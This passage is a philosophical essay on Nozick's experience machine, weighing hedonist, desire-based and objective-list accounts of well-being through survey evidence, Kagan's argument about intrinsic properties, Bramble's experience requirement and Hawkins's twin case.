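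How damaging this is depends on how indifferent she is. Many people who say they don't care about "contact with reality" still want their husbands to love them, and the tank frustrates that desire whatever they say about the machine. A real counterexample would have to be someone who has thought it through and wants nothing beyond her own experiences, such as a woman who cares only for the sound of music and not whether anyone is playing it. A desire theorist can say with some plausibility that the tank would suit her. Bramble's judgement is much more compelling about people with ordinary attachments, but the desire theorist can explain what they would lose.

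*Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) defends a version of subjectivism that can explain rather more. On this view, our attitudes make a thing good for us just when we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and the thing itself is then good for us, as well as the pleasure. Suppose a man who says he would happily plug in spends his time in the tank delighting in his friends' affection. Since he takes pleasure in having friends, having them would be good for him, but he has none. His earlier indifference to the machine doesn't change this. Pallies also says that a person who visits a depressed friend purely from duty, and takes no pleasure in it, doesn't seem to benefit directly from doing what he was motivated to do. The same could be said of a soldier who is moved only by duty, so the view avoids the difficulty that Barrett raised for Overvold.

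Pallies claims his theory avoids the experience machine objection because a rich and fulfilling life contains many goods, such as friends, that a simulation of it lacks. He is right if the two lives feel the same. But Nozick's machine may offer much more pleasure than you could get outside it, and Pallies accepts that pleasure is itself good for us. Whether the extra pleasure makes up for the missing friends depends on how much each is worth.

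### For whose sake?

Barrett tries to keep the desire theory while excluding the stranger's recovery by proposing that something is good for me to the extent that I want it *for my own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what they want and how strongly they want it. Barrett adds the desire's target, the person for whose sake they want it. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. He wants the same thing in both cases, and may want it just as strongly.

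This account handles the mother's case better than Overvold's test does. She may want to look after her daughter for the girl's sake, for her own sake, or partly for both, and doing so bears on her own good only so far as she wants it for her own sake. We can apply the account without imagining her without her love for the child. A soldier can likewise want to do his duty without wanting it for his own sake.

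The proposal seems circular. If wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because it would be good for me, the theory explains well-being in terms of well-being. Barrett denies that it is circular. He thinks a desire's target, the person for whose sake you want something, is a basic psychological fact about the desire, as its strength may be, and needs no definition in terms of anything else. If a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for nobody's in particular. In each case, you could want this without wanting it as a means to something else.

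Barrett's examples make it plausible that desires differ in this way, and if so, his definition need not be circular. But the definition does not restore the quick argument from refusal. A desire for contact with reality might have no target, just as Barrett allows that someone may want there to be beauty in the world for no one's sake. A physicist might refuse the machine because she wants to know how the universe began, without wanting this for her own sake or anyone else's. On Barrett's theory, satisfying that desire would not benefit her. To find out whether her refusal concerns her own good, we would have to ask for whose sake she wants to know. She may find that question no easier to answer than whether she would be better off in the tank.

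## Do people refuse for reasons other than their own good?

Some people refuse for reasons other than their own good. When researchers ask them why, they mention their children, partners and responsibilities. It is less clear how many refusals depend on such reasons, and whether changing the story can remove them. Moral reasons are easier to remove, since a storyteller can stipulate that the children will be safe. But a person may also refuse because she finds life in a tank ugly, stunted or pointless. Changing other details of the story wouldn't remove that reason, because she objects to the tank itself.

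### What people say when they refuse

In the survey already mentioned, from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) also asked students for their reasons. Of the 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, 66 refused Nozick's 1974 machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one answer, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". In 2018 Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople experience machine cases, and some of the philosophers who refused also cited other people. One wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another worried that a girlfriend would be sad.

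The Internet Encyclopedia doesn't count these moral answers separately. It reports that 34 per cent of those who refused in Weijers's study, or about 22 people, disregarded something stipulated in the story. Some of them worried that the machine would break down, so if all the moral answers belong to this group, probably well under a third of the students gave one. In Löhr's study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who refused, and 39 per cent of the laypeople, either ignored a stipulation or imagined something that wasn't in the story. Those figures also mix moral answers with others.

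Counting the stated reasons would not settle much anyway. A student who has four reasons for refusing may write down only one. Weijers also allows that the reason a person states may not be what moved her, since the real cause could be unconscious. He suggests that people who made up a reason may be partly offset by people who were moved by that same reason but couldn't put it into words. That might be so, but the two groups may differ in size. Eight of the 66 also gave explanations that were no help.

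Some of the answers are also hard to classify. The philosopher who can't ignore her husband and son may mean that they need her, or she may mean that she needs them, in which case she is talking about her own good. An objective list theorist who counts family love as part of a person's good would say that she loses something by leaving, no matter how her family gets on without her. The answer about the girlfriend is clearer, because it mentions only the girlfriend's feelings.

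### Everyone else can plug in too

Silverstein points out that a person in the tank can no longer work for a political cause, repay a debt or help anyone in need, and many people find it morally repugnant to abandon these things. He nevertheless thinks Nozick dealt with this problem by supposing that everyone else has the same option. He reasons that if everyone is on a machine, our obligation to help others is irrelevant, and if hedonism is true, we could do nothing for them that their machines don't already do. Since most people would still refuse, he concludes that moral considerations can't explain their refusal.

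He concedes too much here. Nozick said only that other people may use the machines, and he expected most to refuse. A mother who accepts the story as told, and who assumes that others will answer much as she does, should expect her daughter to stay outside, where the girl may fall ill or run out of money. Silverstein's argument works only if the daughter is already in a tank. The other half of the argument depends on hedonism being true, which the mother may not believe. If she has borrowed money from a friend, she will probably think she still owes it, even though the friend is free to enter a machine.

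A more careful storyteller could close these gaps by specifying that everyone the mother knows has already entered, that she has paid her debts, and that nobody left outside needs help. The remaining worry is that readers might not respond to the story as told.

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, doubts that readers can set aside their moral concerns when told to. He compares them to jurors in a sexual violence case who are told to suspend their moral judgement because the accused is mentally incapable. The jurors may not manage it, even if they are instructed to. He adds that moral norms are by nature strong and universal, so people can't easily set one aside for a single case.

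The comparison with jurors is fair, but the further argument seems mistaken. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong can still say which bet would pay best without making an exception to her principles. Similarly, a reader can say that plugging in would be good for someone while thinking that nobody should do it. Keeping the two judgements apart may still be difficult, but the difficulty would be psychological and wouldn't follow from what a norm is.

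Buscicchi lists more moral objections than Silverstein does, and some of the additional ones don't depend on anyone needing help. Following Adam Kolber, he suggests that common-sense morality condemns plugging in as self-indulgent. He also quotes Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's complaint that a person in the machine "wastes all of the potential one has to improve the lives of others". Rawlette's complaint loses its force if others are as well off as they can be, but the charge of self-indulgence may still apply, because people can think badly of someone who lies in bed all day even when she has nothing to do.

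A person who calls the machine self-indulgent admits only that it would be pleasant, not that it would be good for her. People call a third slice of cake self-indulgent without thinking that it is good for them, and a critic of hedonism can call the machine self-indulgent in the same sense.

Even hedonistic utilitarians, who think we should produce as much happiness as possible for everyone, would usually have to refuse. Buscicchi points out that a utilitarian who stays outside might persuade two other people to plug in, creating two blissful lives instead of one. She may morally enter only when every other sentient being is already in a machine and there are no future generations to consider. He infers that moral views probably distort philosophers' answers as well as other people's, since hardly any moral theory that philosophers hold supports plugging in.

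Buscicchi also draws on experiments by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, who asked people to rate actions ranging from murder to eating. Sometimes people rated whether an action was morally good or bad, and sometimes whether it was "pragmatically or hedonically" good or bad. The moral ratings tended to be faster and more extreme, and people who made them were more inclined to say that everyone should act the same way. In one experiment, each participant rated the same action in both ways, switching between the two within seconds. Buscicchi thinks our verdicts on the machine look like moral verdicts because they too are quick, intense and universal.

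He offers no measurements of how quickly or intensely people judge the machine, so the resemblance is a guess. The experiments are also partly evidence against him. If people can switch from a moral to a non-moral rating in seconds, and their answers change when they do, then telling them to set morality aside has some effect. But this doesn't show that they can isolate a judgement about well-being. The participants were judging what was practical or pleasant, and someone who rates the machine for pleasantness will rate it highly. Critics of hedonism want to know what people think is good for a person when nobody has told them to equate that with pleasure.

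### Taking the family away

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine. In the scenario, they had tried the machine before, and their experiences in it were vastly more enjoyable and varied than normal life, with no illness or disability. They were asked what would be the best thing to do "for yourself", ignoring any effects on family, friends, other dependants and society. Forty-two per cent answered that it would be best to accept the place.

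Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family, friends and dependants had accepted places in machines of their own. There would be no more contact with them, inside a machine or outside. In this group, 68 per cent said that they should accept a place themselves.

The first group had already been told to ignore their families. If they all did, a sense of duty didn't affect their answers, and the higher figure in the second group must have another cause, the obvious one being that life outside is worse for you when everyone you love has gone. Weijers reads the result this way and concludes that losing one's existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But if some people in the first group couldn't put their children out of their minds, part of the rise may come from the second group's relief at having no children who need them. The experiment can't separate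 these explanations, because removing the family removes both the people one might have to help and those one might enjoy being with.

A better test would keep the family outside the machine and make sure that they lose nothing. For example, a perfect double could take the mother's place without her daughter ever noticing. If many more people then thought it best to accept, concern for the daughter had probably affected the earlier answers. If the figure stayed near 42 per cent, it would seem that people wanted the relationship for themselves. However, this version could also affect people's answers by raising a new moral objection, since the mother would be leaving her daughter to be brought up by an impostor.

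Whatever explains the rise, 32 per cent of the second group still thought they should stay out. Their reason can't have been that their families needed them at home, though a few may have been concerned about strangers.

### Leaving home for ever

Kawall describes a case without a machine, so it needs no story about the machine's safety or the family's welfare. Someone offers you an extremely happy and productive life, which would also produce more happiness for others. To have it, you must leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. Kawall thinks most people would refuse. He infers that the machine itself plays little part in our reaction to Nozick's story, and that we would turn down almost any other life, in the real world or out of it, if it meant abandoning the commitments we already have.

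Neither a love of reality nor a general concern for others can explain refusing this offer, because the new life is as real as the old one, its accomplishments are genuine, and it makes the world happier. The remaining explanation is attachment to particular people and projects. If that attachment is strong enough to make us refuse a better real life, it is strong enough to make us refuse the experience machine, and we can explain the refusal without supposing that contact with reality is good for us.

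Kawall also considers whether we can trust our preferences about lives we have never tried. John Stuart Mill held that only someone who has had both experiences is competent to compare them. Kawall answers that a man who has never been shot can reasonably prefer sipping a fine whiskey to being shot, because he knows enough about guns and pain. Kawall therefore accepts the refusal to enter the machine as a reasonable preference, but denies that it is a preference about well-being.

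Kawall's case is less decisive than he suggests. The machine would take away both a person's family and her contact with reality, and each loss can be a good reason to refuse. To show that losing contact with reality plays no part in her refusal, Kawall would need evidence that people with little to leave behind would plug in. He gives none. He also gives no evidence for his claim that most people would refuse the happier life abroad, and many emigrants have accepted roughly that bargain on worse terms.

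It is also unclear what refusing to leave home shows about well-being. Kawall treats our commitments as competing with our own good, so a woman who stays with her friends may be giving up a better life for their sake. But she might think that no career, however happy, would compensate her for losing them. In that case, she is judging her own good, and a hedonist has to reject her judgement if the new life really is more pleasant. The same disagreement then remains, but it is about the value of friendship instead of reality.

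### The body in the tank

Silverstein thinks other motives are much harder to remove than moral ones. A life in the tank is unattractive, so it lacks aesthetic value. It also seems to lack perfectionist value, because on most plausible accounts we develop our nature by doing things in the real world. Silverstein's example is Karl Marx, who held that humans are productive and social by nature. On this view, the best specimen of a human life would include labour and the company of others, and a person in the tank has neither.

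Whether people lose perfectionist value in the machine depends on what human nature is. Silverstein notes that Thomas Hurka, who has written at length on perfectionism, allows that life in the machine lacks nothing on some accounts of human nature. If our nature is to reason, as Aristotle is sometimes taken to have thought, a mathematician in the machine might do very well. Suppose the machine gives her the experience of working at a desk but leaves the thinking to her, and she proves a theorem. The desk and the applause are illusions, but the proof is valid. Hurka prefers a more demanding view.

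A storyteller can add a nurse for the children without changing the machine, but can't remove the motionless body and the mistaken beliefs. These make the life unattractive, but without them the person would simply be having a good time, not living in an experience machine. A cleaner tank or a comfortable bed would remove some of the disgust, but many people would still find it sad or absurd for someone to lie still for forty years believing she is climbing a mountain.

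Bramble adds meaning and achievement to the list, citing a 2006 article by Chris Heathwood, among others, for this kind of explanation. A reader may think that a life in the machine would be meaningless or would achieve nothing, and this may affect her judgment of the person's well-being. Yet it seems that a life can be meaningful without going well for the person living it. For example, a dissident who spends thirty years in prison for a cause that later triumphs has had a meaningful life, but it would be odd to tell his children that things went well for him.

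Weijers's 2018 survey has two findings that bear on this question, though both are weak evidence. Participants who agreed more strongly that they lead a purposeful and meaningful life were more inclined to say that they should stay out of the machine. With some of their other answers held constant, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of that reply by about 1.55 in the first group and 1.42 in the second. Neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Weijers notes that he tried many variables without correcting for having done so. In the same analysis of the first group, participants who reported supportive and rewarding relationships were less inclined to say they should stay out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse because of those they love.

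Even a solid correlation between having a meaningful life and refusing the machine could be explained in two ways. People with meaningful lives might refuse because they value meaning more than their own good, or they might think a meaningful life is better for the person who has it, and so refuse when asked what would be best for them.

Other philosophers had drawn this distinction before Silverstein used it. He quotes Peter Railton, who wrote in 1989 that some of what is important to a person depends on its contribution to how well her life goes, while some has to do with other kinds of value her life might have, for herself or for others. For example, a woman may care a great deal that her own life is honest or beautiful without thinking that its honesty or beauty does her any good. Jeffrey Goldsworthy drew a similar distinction in 1992 between what is good for us and what is simply good.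 Nicholas Kreuder's 2023 reply to Nozick has the same contrast in its title, *The Good Life and the Life That's Good for You*.

L. W. Sumner wrote in 1996 that if life in the tank could be going well for the person while lacking other sorts of value, the lesson may be that "welfare tracks only one dimension of the value of a life", not that mental state theories are wrong about welfare. He did not ultimately accept this defense of mental state theories. Silverstein lists him among the prominent philosophers who think the machine defeats hedonism, and quotes his complaint that such theories are "too interior and solipsistic". Someone can evidently distinguish welfare from other kinds of value and still judge that the person in the tank is badly off.

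### A better life for me to live

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin wrote that he prefers to be in touch with reality because it would make "a better life for me to live". He considered the rival explanations, that it would be morally or aesthetically better or more noble, and expressly denied that any of these was his reason.

Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that we should distrust his confidence because it is so hard to tell which kind of value an intuition is about. Kawall reinterprets Griffin as being committed to having genuine relationships with people and willing to give up some of his own well-being to have them, much as a soldier gives up his life for his comrades. Kawall adds that Griffin would be devastated to discover that he had been living in a pleasant deception, but would not suffer this misery if he never found out. He suspects that we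 are picturing the misery when we judge that the deception is bad for Griffin.

Griffin might be wrong about himself in two ways. He may have mislabelled his judgement, calling the life "better for me" when he actually thinks it would be nobler. Or he may be judging his own good, as he says, but reaching that judgement only because of his distaste for the tank. His testimony is fairly good evidence against the first mistake, because he is a philosopher of well-being who named the alternatives one by one. It is hardly any evidence against the second, since people can't usually observe what causes their judgements. Bramble treats these as separate criticisms of Nozick. The second is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that we should distrust a judgement because its cause has nothing to do with its truth.

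The strongest form of the first criticism is that nobody can judge well-being alone when thinking about the machine. Bramble attributes this doubt to Rawlette and reports that most commentators disagree with her, citing David Sobel and Jonathan Glover. He regards the matter as "hardly resolved". Buscicchi gives a further reason to doubt that philosophers manage it. They have long objected to hedonism by describing people who enjoy dreadful things, such as a sadist or, in Fred Feldman's example, a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children. Many readers feel that such pleasures can't make a life better. But as Feldman pointed out, the terrorist's life may be wicked without being bad for the terrorist. If philosophers have confused morality with well-being in these cases, they may be doing the same with the machine.

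In ordinary life, though, people often separate what was good for someone from what was right. Friends may say that a woman did the right thing in nursing her father and that it ruined her thirties. Hedonists need this distinction too. When Kawall says that the soldier on the grenade sacrificed his own well-being, he expects readers to see that the act was admirable but bad for the soldier. If we couldn't judge the soldier's well-being separately, the example wouldn't support his argument. A hedonist who says that we can't do this for the machine therefore needs to explain why the machine is different.

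One answer is that the soldier's case is easy because morality and self-interest so plainly conflict. But if hedonism is true, they conflict just as sharply in the case of the machine. Someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss for the sake of truth, duty or beauty is then making one of the greatest sacrifices imaginable, and we would expect her to notice. The soldier and the woman who nurses her father both know what they are giving up. But people who refuse the machine probably don't often feel heroic, and Griffin doesn't describe himself as giving anything up.

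A hedonist could say that this is because they can't picture the bliss. Everyone can imagine being blown up, but most of us can't imagine a lifetime of unprecedented pleasure, so it is easy to decline. This reply is plausible, but it differs from the explanation that people refuse for moral and aesthetic reasons. If this reply is right, people do consider their own good but underestimate what the machine would add to it.

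### Does the hedonist need more than a possible motive?

How much the hedonist has to show depends on what the critic claims. If the critic claims that the experience machine refutes hedonism outright, the hedonist can defeat the argument with a possible alternative explanation of why people refuse. Silverstein mostly claims only that such an explanation is possible. He says that we might be unable to disentangle our intuitions and that this uncertainty lessens their force, but that some strong intuitions about well-being seem to remain.

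If the critic instead offers the refusal only as evidence, its weight depends on how common the other motives are, as the invented figures given earlier illustrate. Pointing out that another motive exists doesn't establish how common it is.

A hedonist also can't dismiss a judgement merely because it might have another motive, since that rule would undermine Silverstein's own argument against trusting our desires. His argument describes a world of joyless cigarette addicts and relies on our judgement that smoking does them no good. But their lives are also ugly and stunted, so by his standards we might be mistaking our distaste for a judgement about their well-being. If that possibility doesn't undermine his example, the same kind of possibility doesn't by itself undermine Nozick's.

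So the hedonist should try to show that people refuse because of these other motives. Silverstein predicts that life in the machine may seem less objectionable once we have the various kinds of value firmly in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia agrees that plugging in becomes more appealing if we reason carefully to dismiss our moral concerns. This is a testable claim about what people would think after reflection. For now, it rests on the impressions of philosophers sympathetic to hedonism, and the contrary claim rests on those of Griffin and others who are not.

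We can test the role of moral motives more sharply by reversing them. Suppose that a charity will cure a thousand blind children for every person who enters a machine for life. A woman with no dependants enters. Morality now favours entering, and nobody could call her self-indulgent. If the machine seemed bad for people only because entering it seemed wrong, she should now seem lucky, because the right choice was also the best one for her. Many readers will probably feel that she has made a sacrifice, and will admire her for it. That suggests that moral motives don't fully explain why the machine seems bad for people. It doesn't quite show that readers think she is worse off, because "sacrifice" can also mean giving up something one cares about.

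No similar reversal is available for perfectionist value or meaning. The closest case is someone with very little of either to lose, such as a man who lives alone, has no friends or ambitions, and spends his days half-watching old television programmes. Entering the machine seems a much better idea for him. A hedonist can say that we object to the machine because it deprives people of excellence and meaning, and this man has almost none. But the critic can explain the case equally well, because she thinks friendship, achievement and an understanding of the world are good for people, and he has almost none of those either.

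The example can't separate these explanations because they appeal to the same features of a life. Developing our nature, as the perfectionist understands it, and living a meaningful life both consist largely of the friendships and achievements that critics of hedonism count as parts of well-being. We can't hold those friendships and achievements fixed while varying how meaningful a life is, or how fully it develops our nature, to see which of these people are responding to. If someone refuses the machine because she wants to accomplish something real, a hedonist and an objective list theorist can both accept that this is her reason. They disagree about whether accomplishing it would be good for her, which she may never have considered.

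## Can a fact you never experience be good or bad for you?

A woman in the machine hasn't finished a novel, has no real friends and has few true beliefs about her surroundings, but she never finds out. Critics of hedonism think she is worse off. Some philosophers reply that the machine deprives her of these things without harming her, because something she never experiences can't be good or bad for her. This reply depends on what it takes to benefit somebody, not on why people refuse the machine. Its main difficulty is that betrayal seems to harm people who never learn of it.

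### Kagan on what a benefit is

Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992) that well-being covers much less than philosophers suppose. His central argument has three steps:

1. Something is of ultimate benefit to a person only if it makes a difference to her intrinsic properties.
2. A person is just a body and a mind.
3. So something is of ultimate benefit to a person only if it makes a difference to her body or her mind.

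Kagan argues that an ultimate benefit, meaning one that is good for a person in itself, must change her intrinsic properties. These are the properties she has regardless of anything outside her, such as her blood pressure or her mood. Being an aunt is a relational property. A woman asleep in Leeds becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth in Sydney, but her intrinsic properties stay the same. The news may delight her when she wakes, and on Kagan's view the delight can benefit her, but the birth alone cannot. Kagan defends the first step of his argument, that a benefit must affect the person who receives it, by remarking that otherwise "there would be nothing in it for" the person.

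The journal misprinted the second step of Kagan's argument as the claim that a person is a collection of mental states, and later published an erratum. The misprinted version would lead straight to a mental state theory, but the version Kagan wrote allows for bodily goods that nobody notices, such as healthy arteries. Someone who accepts Kagan's version could still say that floating in a tank for forty years is bad for a woman because of what it does to her muscles, but not because she has no friends, since having friends depends on other people. Knowledge and achievement also depend on the world outside her, so if the argument works, it rules out most objective list theories and the usual desire theories.

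The second step gives the argument less support than it seems to. A woman who is just a body and a mind can still be somebody's mother and owe somebody money. If relational facts like these can be true of her, it isn't obvious why they can't be good or bad for her. The argument therefore depends on the first step, which is the claim a critic of hedonism denies.

The blog post *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005) quotes Kagan's argument at length and at first treats it as a serious threat to any theory that counts worldly success as part of welfare. In a note added later, the author objects that Kagan equivocates on what it means to affect someone. Suppose a man secretly sells his mother's house while she is at sea. He has affected her in the ordinary sense of doing something to her, even though her body and mind are unchanged. It is hard to deny that a benefit or harm must affect a person in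 this sense, but much easier to deny that it must change her intrinsic properties.

Kagan's principle does have the advantage of explaining why the recovery of Parfit's stranger does nothing for you, and why one more cut cheek does nothing for Confucius. Desire theorists agree about these cases but, as the earlier discussion of Overvold showed, they have trouble finding a rule that gives the right answers.

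### The deceived businessman

In *Me and My Life* (1994), Kagan describes a businessman who dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is a success. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, the neighbours pretended to respect him because he gave to charity, and his partner was stealing from the firm, which will soon go bankrupt. His experiences were exactly what they would have been if his beliefs had been true.

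It is hard to believe that the businessman's life went as well as a life can go. Philosophers usually take such cases to refute mental state theories, but Kagan argues that they have confused how well off a person is with how well her life goes. The businessman's life includes his marriage and his firm, so his wife's affair and his partner's thefts can make it go badly, but it doesn't follow that they made *him* badly off. Kagan had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the 1992 paper, where he observed that identifying a person with facts about her body and mind is much more plausible than identifying her life with them.

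The distinction gives hedonists a new answer to Nozick. They can agree that the woman in the tank is missing something important, but say that this makes her life worse without making her worse off. They then don't have to explain people's reaction as a moral scruple or a dislike of the tank. This answer is difficult to state under standard definitions, which equate how well off a person is with how well her life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, defines well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person.

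Ordinary speech gives Kagan some support. If a scientist is in hospital with severe depression while her vaccine wipes out a disease, we might say that her life's work is going very well but that she is in a terrible state. It would be odd to tell her sister that, overall, she is doing quite well.

Betrayal is harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose the businessman's brother learns the truth after the funeral. He would probably feel sorry for the businessman and angry on his behalf, which would be strange if only the life had gone wrong and the man was fine. Kawall suspected that when we judge a pleasant deception to be bad, we are picturing the misery of discovering it. That may be part of the explanation here too, but the brother knows that the businessman will never discover the betrayal.

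Even if being well off and having one's life go well are different things, they could both be part of a person's good. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares two lives with the same total momentary well-being, one that rises from misery to happiness and one that falls from happiness to misery. Many people prefer the rising life. Velleman separates how well someone is doing at a given time from how good her life is, much as Kagan separates the person from the life, but he treats both as judgements about her welfare. So Kagan's distinction isn't enough without his argument about intrinsic properties, and it can't make up for that argument's weaknesses.

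Kagan accepts that his view makes well-being less important. If a person's good includes only what is in her, he writes, then pursuing goods outside her will often matter far more. The hedonist could therefore be right that the machine is best for the woman, and it could still be a bad choice for her to make, even if she considers only herself and her life. The 2005 blog post makes a similar point about people who think we should maximise welfare. They could simply start maximising both kinds of personal good, and the post expresses uncertainty about what the change of vocabulary would achieve.

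### Why hedonists want an experience requirement

Kagan's argument allows that an unnoticed bodily change might benefit someone. Many hedonists hold a stricter view, that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experience. Philosophers call this the experience requirement, a phrase from James Griffin.

Bramble is a hedonist, although he presents the machine as a problem for both hedonism and desire theories. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he says the only really compelling motivation for hedonism is the experience requirement, which holds that things can benefit or harm us only by affecting our experiences. If the requirement is true, he reasons, that is probably because benefiting and harming just consist in affecting experiences. In that case, they probably consist in affecting pleasures and pains.

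Someone might accept the requirement but resist the first of these inferences by saying that a benefit needs both a pleasure and something real, such as actual fame. Bramble answers that this view still violates the requirement. A woman who enjoys her fame could lose it without finding out and go on feeling the same pleasure. The view implies that she has lost a benefit, although her experience has not changed.

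The requirement concerns what a person's experience is like, not what she notices about it. Bramble borrows an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denies being angry about the washing-up while his wife can see that he is. Haybron points out that tense people often don't realize they are tense until someone massages them. Everyday cases of deception are therefore less clear than they look. A man whose wife is having an affair may get slightly less warmth at breakfast for ten years. He may never notice, but his days are a little worse, and a hedonist can count that as a harm. To test the requirement, a philosopher has to stipulate, as Kagan does, that the deceived man's experiences are exactly the same as they would have been if his wife had been faithful.

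Bramble also thinks the requirement commits hedonists to the view that a sensation is pleasant because of how it feels. Heathwood and others hold instead that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be having it. On their account, a neutral tingling could become a pleasure when someone starts to want it, and her well-being would then change even though her experience feels the same.

### Van Gogh's fame

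Many people, Bramble among them, find the requirement obvious, because a thing that has no effect on a person's experience doesn't seem to "touch" her. Many others don't find it obvious at all. For them he offers an argument:

1. If events that make no difference to a person's experience could be good or bad for her, then events after her death could be too.
2. Events after a person's death can't be good or bad for her.
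3. So events that make no difference to a person's experience can't be good or bad for her.

To support the second premise, Bramble lists artists who lived sadly and became famous only after they died, such as Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and the singer Nick Drake. They all very much wanted to be appreciated, and now they are, enormously. If posthumous events could be good for people, this success should make their lives less unfortunate. Bramble thinks it plainly doesn't, and that this is part of what makes their lives tragic. To support the first premise, he asks why a person has to be alive to be harmed by something that need not affect her experience. The experience requirement easily explains this, since death ends experience.

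Bramble concedes in a footnote that posthumous success might benefit the dead slightly, and says he can't think of a principled reason why the benefit would always be slight. But the critic doesn't need one, because Van Gogh's despair was so bad that even a large benefit could leave his life an unfortunate one. A fairer comparison is between Dickinson and an imaginary double who lived the same life, but whose poems someone burned the day after she died. If the double's life seems even a little sadder *for her*, that counts against the second premise. Readers will probably disagree, and those who already find the experience requirement plausible will see no difference.

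The first premise is also open to doubt. Some goods require two living people, whatever either of them experiences. A widow who falls in love again is not unfaithful to her late husband, because the marriage ended when he died. A critic can therefore say that the businessman's wife harmed him while he was alive, but that nothing she does after his death can harm him in that way. This explains why death matters without appealing to experience. It works well for love and friendship but less well for success, since a book can go on succeeding or failing after its author dies.

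More generally, a fact may not have to touch someone to be good or bad for her, because it may be enough that she cares about it. Parfit considers someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. On the Success Theory, which counts his desires about his own life, a deception is bad for him even if he never suspects it. The businessman wanted his wife to love him, not just to seem to. He experiences neither her feelings nor the stranger's illness, but her feelings have something to do with him in a way that the illness doesn't. Alwood goes further and argues that every theory of well-being must allow for people who are alienated from their own good. If he is right, the special relation each of us has to our own well-being can't be as close as defenders of the experience requirement think.

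### Molly and Polly

Suppose the machine does persuade someone that more than experience matters to well-being. Hawkins asks what exactly this person has learned, and uses a case she adapts from Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is a hundred. Scientists put her twin sister Polly into a machine just after birth, and it gives her a life that feels the same as Molly's at every moment. If Molly is better off, a person's well-being can't consist only in her mental states. (Whether the comparison really isolates well-being is a further dispute.)

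The case doesn't tell us why Molly is better off. At one point both twins want to visit Japan. Molly goes, and Polly only seems to. One explanation is that Polly doesn't get what she wants, and another is that she doesn't know the truth about her own life. Philosophers have tended to notice only the first explanation, and so to assume that anyone whom the machine persuades should become a desire theorist. Hawkins separates the explanations with four lives that differ only in whether a woman gets something she wants and whether she knows it. She also mentions a third view, which she describes without defending, on which facts have value for a person only if she knows about them. Its verdicts would presumably be those in the last column:

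| The woman's life | If only the facts matter | If only knowledge matters | If facts matter only when known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't get what she wants, and knows it | Worse | Better | Bad |
| Gets what she wants, and knows it | Better | Better | Good |
| Doesn't get what she wants, and never knows | Worse | Worse | Neither |
| Gets what she wants, and never knows | Better | Worse | Neither |

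The businessman belongs in the third row. If only the facts matter, telling him the truth would do him no good in itself. It would benefit him if only knowledge matters, though perhaps only a little compared with the misery it caused. On the view in the last column, his wife's affair is not bad for him until he hears of it. Even before then, he lacks the knowledge of being loved that a man with a loving family has.

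Not all knowledge seems to be good for people. Hawkins, for example, sees little value for herself in knowing how many ants live in her backyard. She would refuse the machine because inside it she wouldn't know what became of the people she loves, and being assured that they would be all right wouldn't comfort her much. She tends to think that knowing what became of them is good for her. But she is also fairly sure that she would want to know even if it weren't, so her refusal isn't evidence that it is good for her.

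Hawkins then asks whether someone who gives up mental state theories must also give up the experience requirement. Her answer is complicated because philosophers use the phrase in two ways. Some mean only that a person can't be well off without good experiences. L. W. Sumner's theory meets this requirement because he holds that well-being is authentic happiness, which a person lacks if her happiness depends on false information or on values that aren't really her own. On his theory, people can be worse off than they think but never better off. But the theory violates the requirement as Griffin and Bramble understand it, because a fact that never enters the businessman's experience can undermine his well-being.

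Sumner's asymmetry also weakens Bramble's argument from posthumous fame. All the artists Bramble names were miserable and succeeded after they died. If nobody can be better off than she feels, their success couldn't have helped them, even if unnoticed betrayals do harm people. To support the experience requirement in full, Bramble needs equally convincing examples of people who died happy and whose hopes then came to nothing.

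Hawkins thinks that a person could reject mental state theories and still keep the requirement in Bramble's sense, by adopting the view in the last column of the table. On that view, the trip to Japan itself is good for Molly, but only because she knows about it, so every good enters her experience. Bramble's point about fame seems to count against this. If Molly knows that her husband loves her, and he then stops loving her but hides it perfectly, she no longer has the good of being loved. Bramble counts anything that leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been as a harm, and by that standard Molly was harmed without any difference to her experience. Hawkins's combination works only if losing a good in this way isn't a harm.

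### Does reality make too many differences?

In *Well-Being: Reality's Role* (2016), Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau give another argument against the idea that reality matters to well-being. People might want to contribute to reality, or to have experiences that represent it correctly. Forcehimes and Semrau argue that if either of these matters to well-being, we have to posit differences in well-being where there are none.

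Suppose two friends spend an evening on a hillside looking at stars. One is watching a star that burned out centuries ago, and the other is watching a star that is still burning. Both believe that their star is still there. If true experience were good for people in itself, the friend whose belief is true would have had a slightly better evening, which is hard to take seriously.

A critic of hedonism can reply that only some facts matter, as Hawkins does about the ants. The star plays no part in either friend's life, whereas the businessman built his whole life around his marriage. The critic must then explain which facts count, and answering "the ones we care about" leads back to the desire theory and its problems. But the hedonist can't settle the matter by saying that the businessman is no worse off than a man whose wife loves him, because that is exactly what they disagree about. Even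 if the two friends on the hillside are equally well off, that is weak evidence about the marriage.

### Kraut's richer mental state theory

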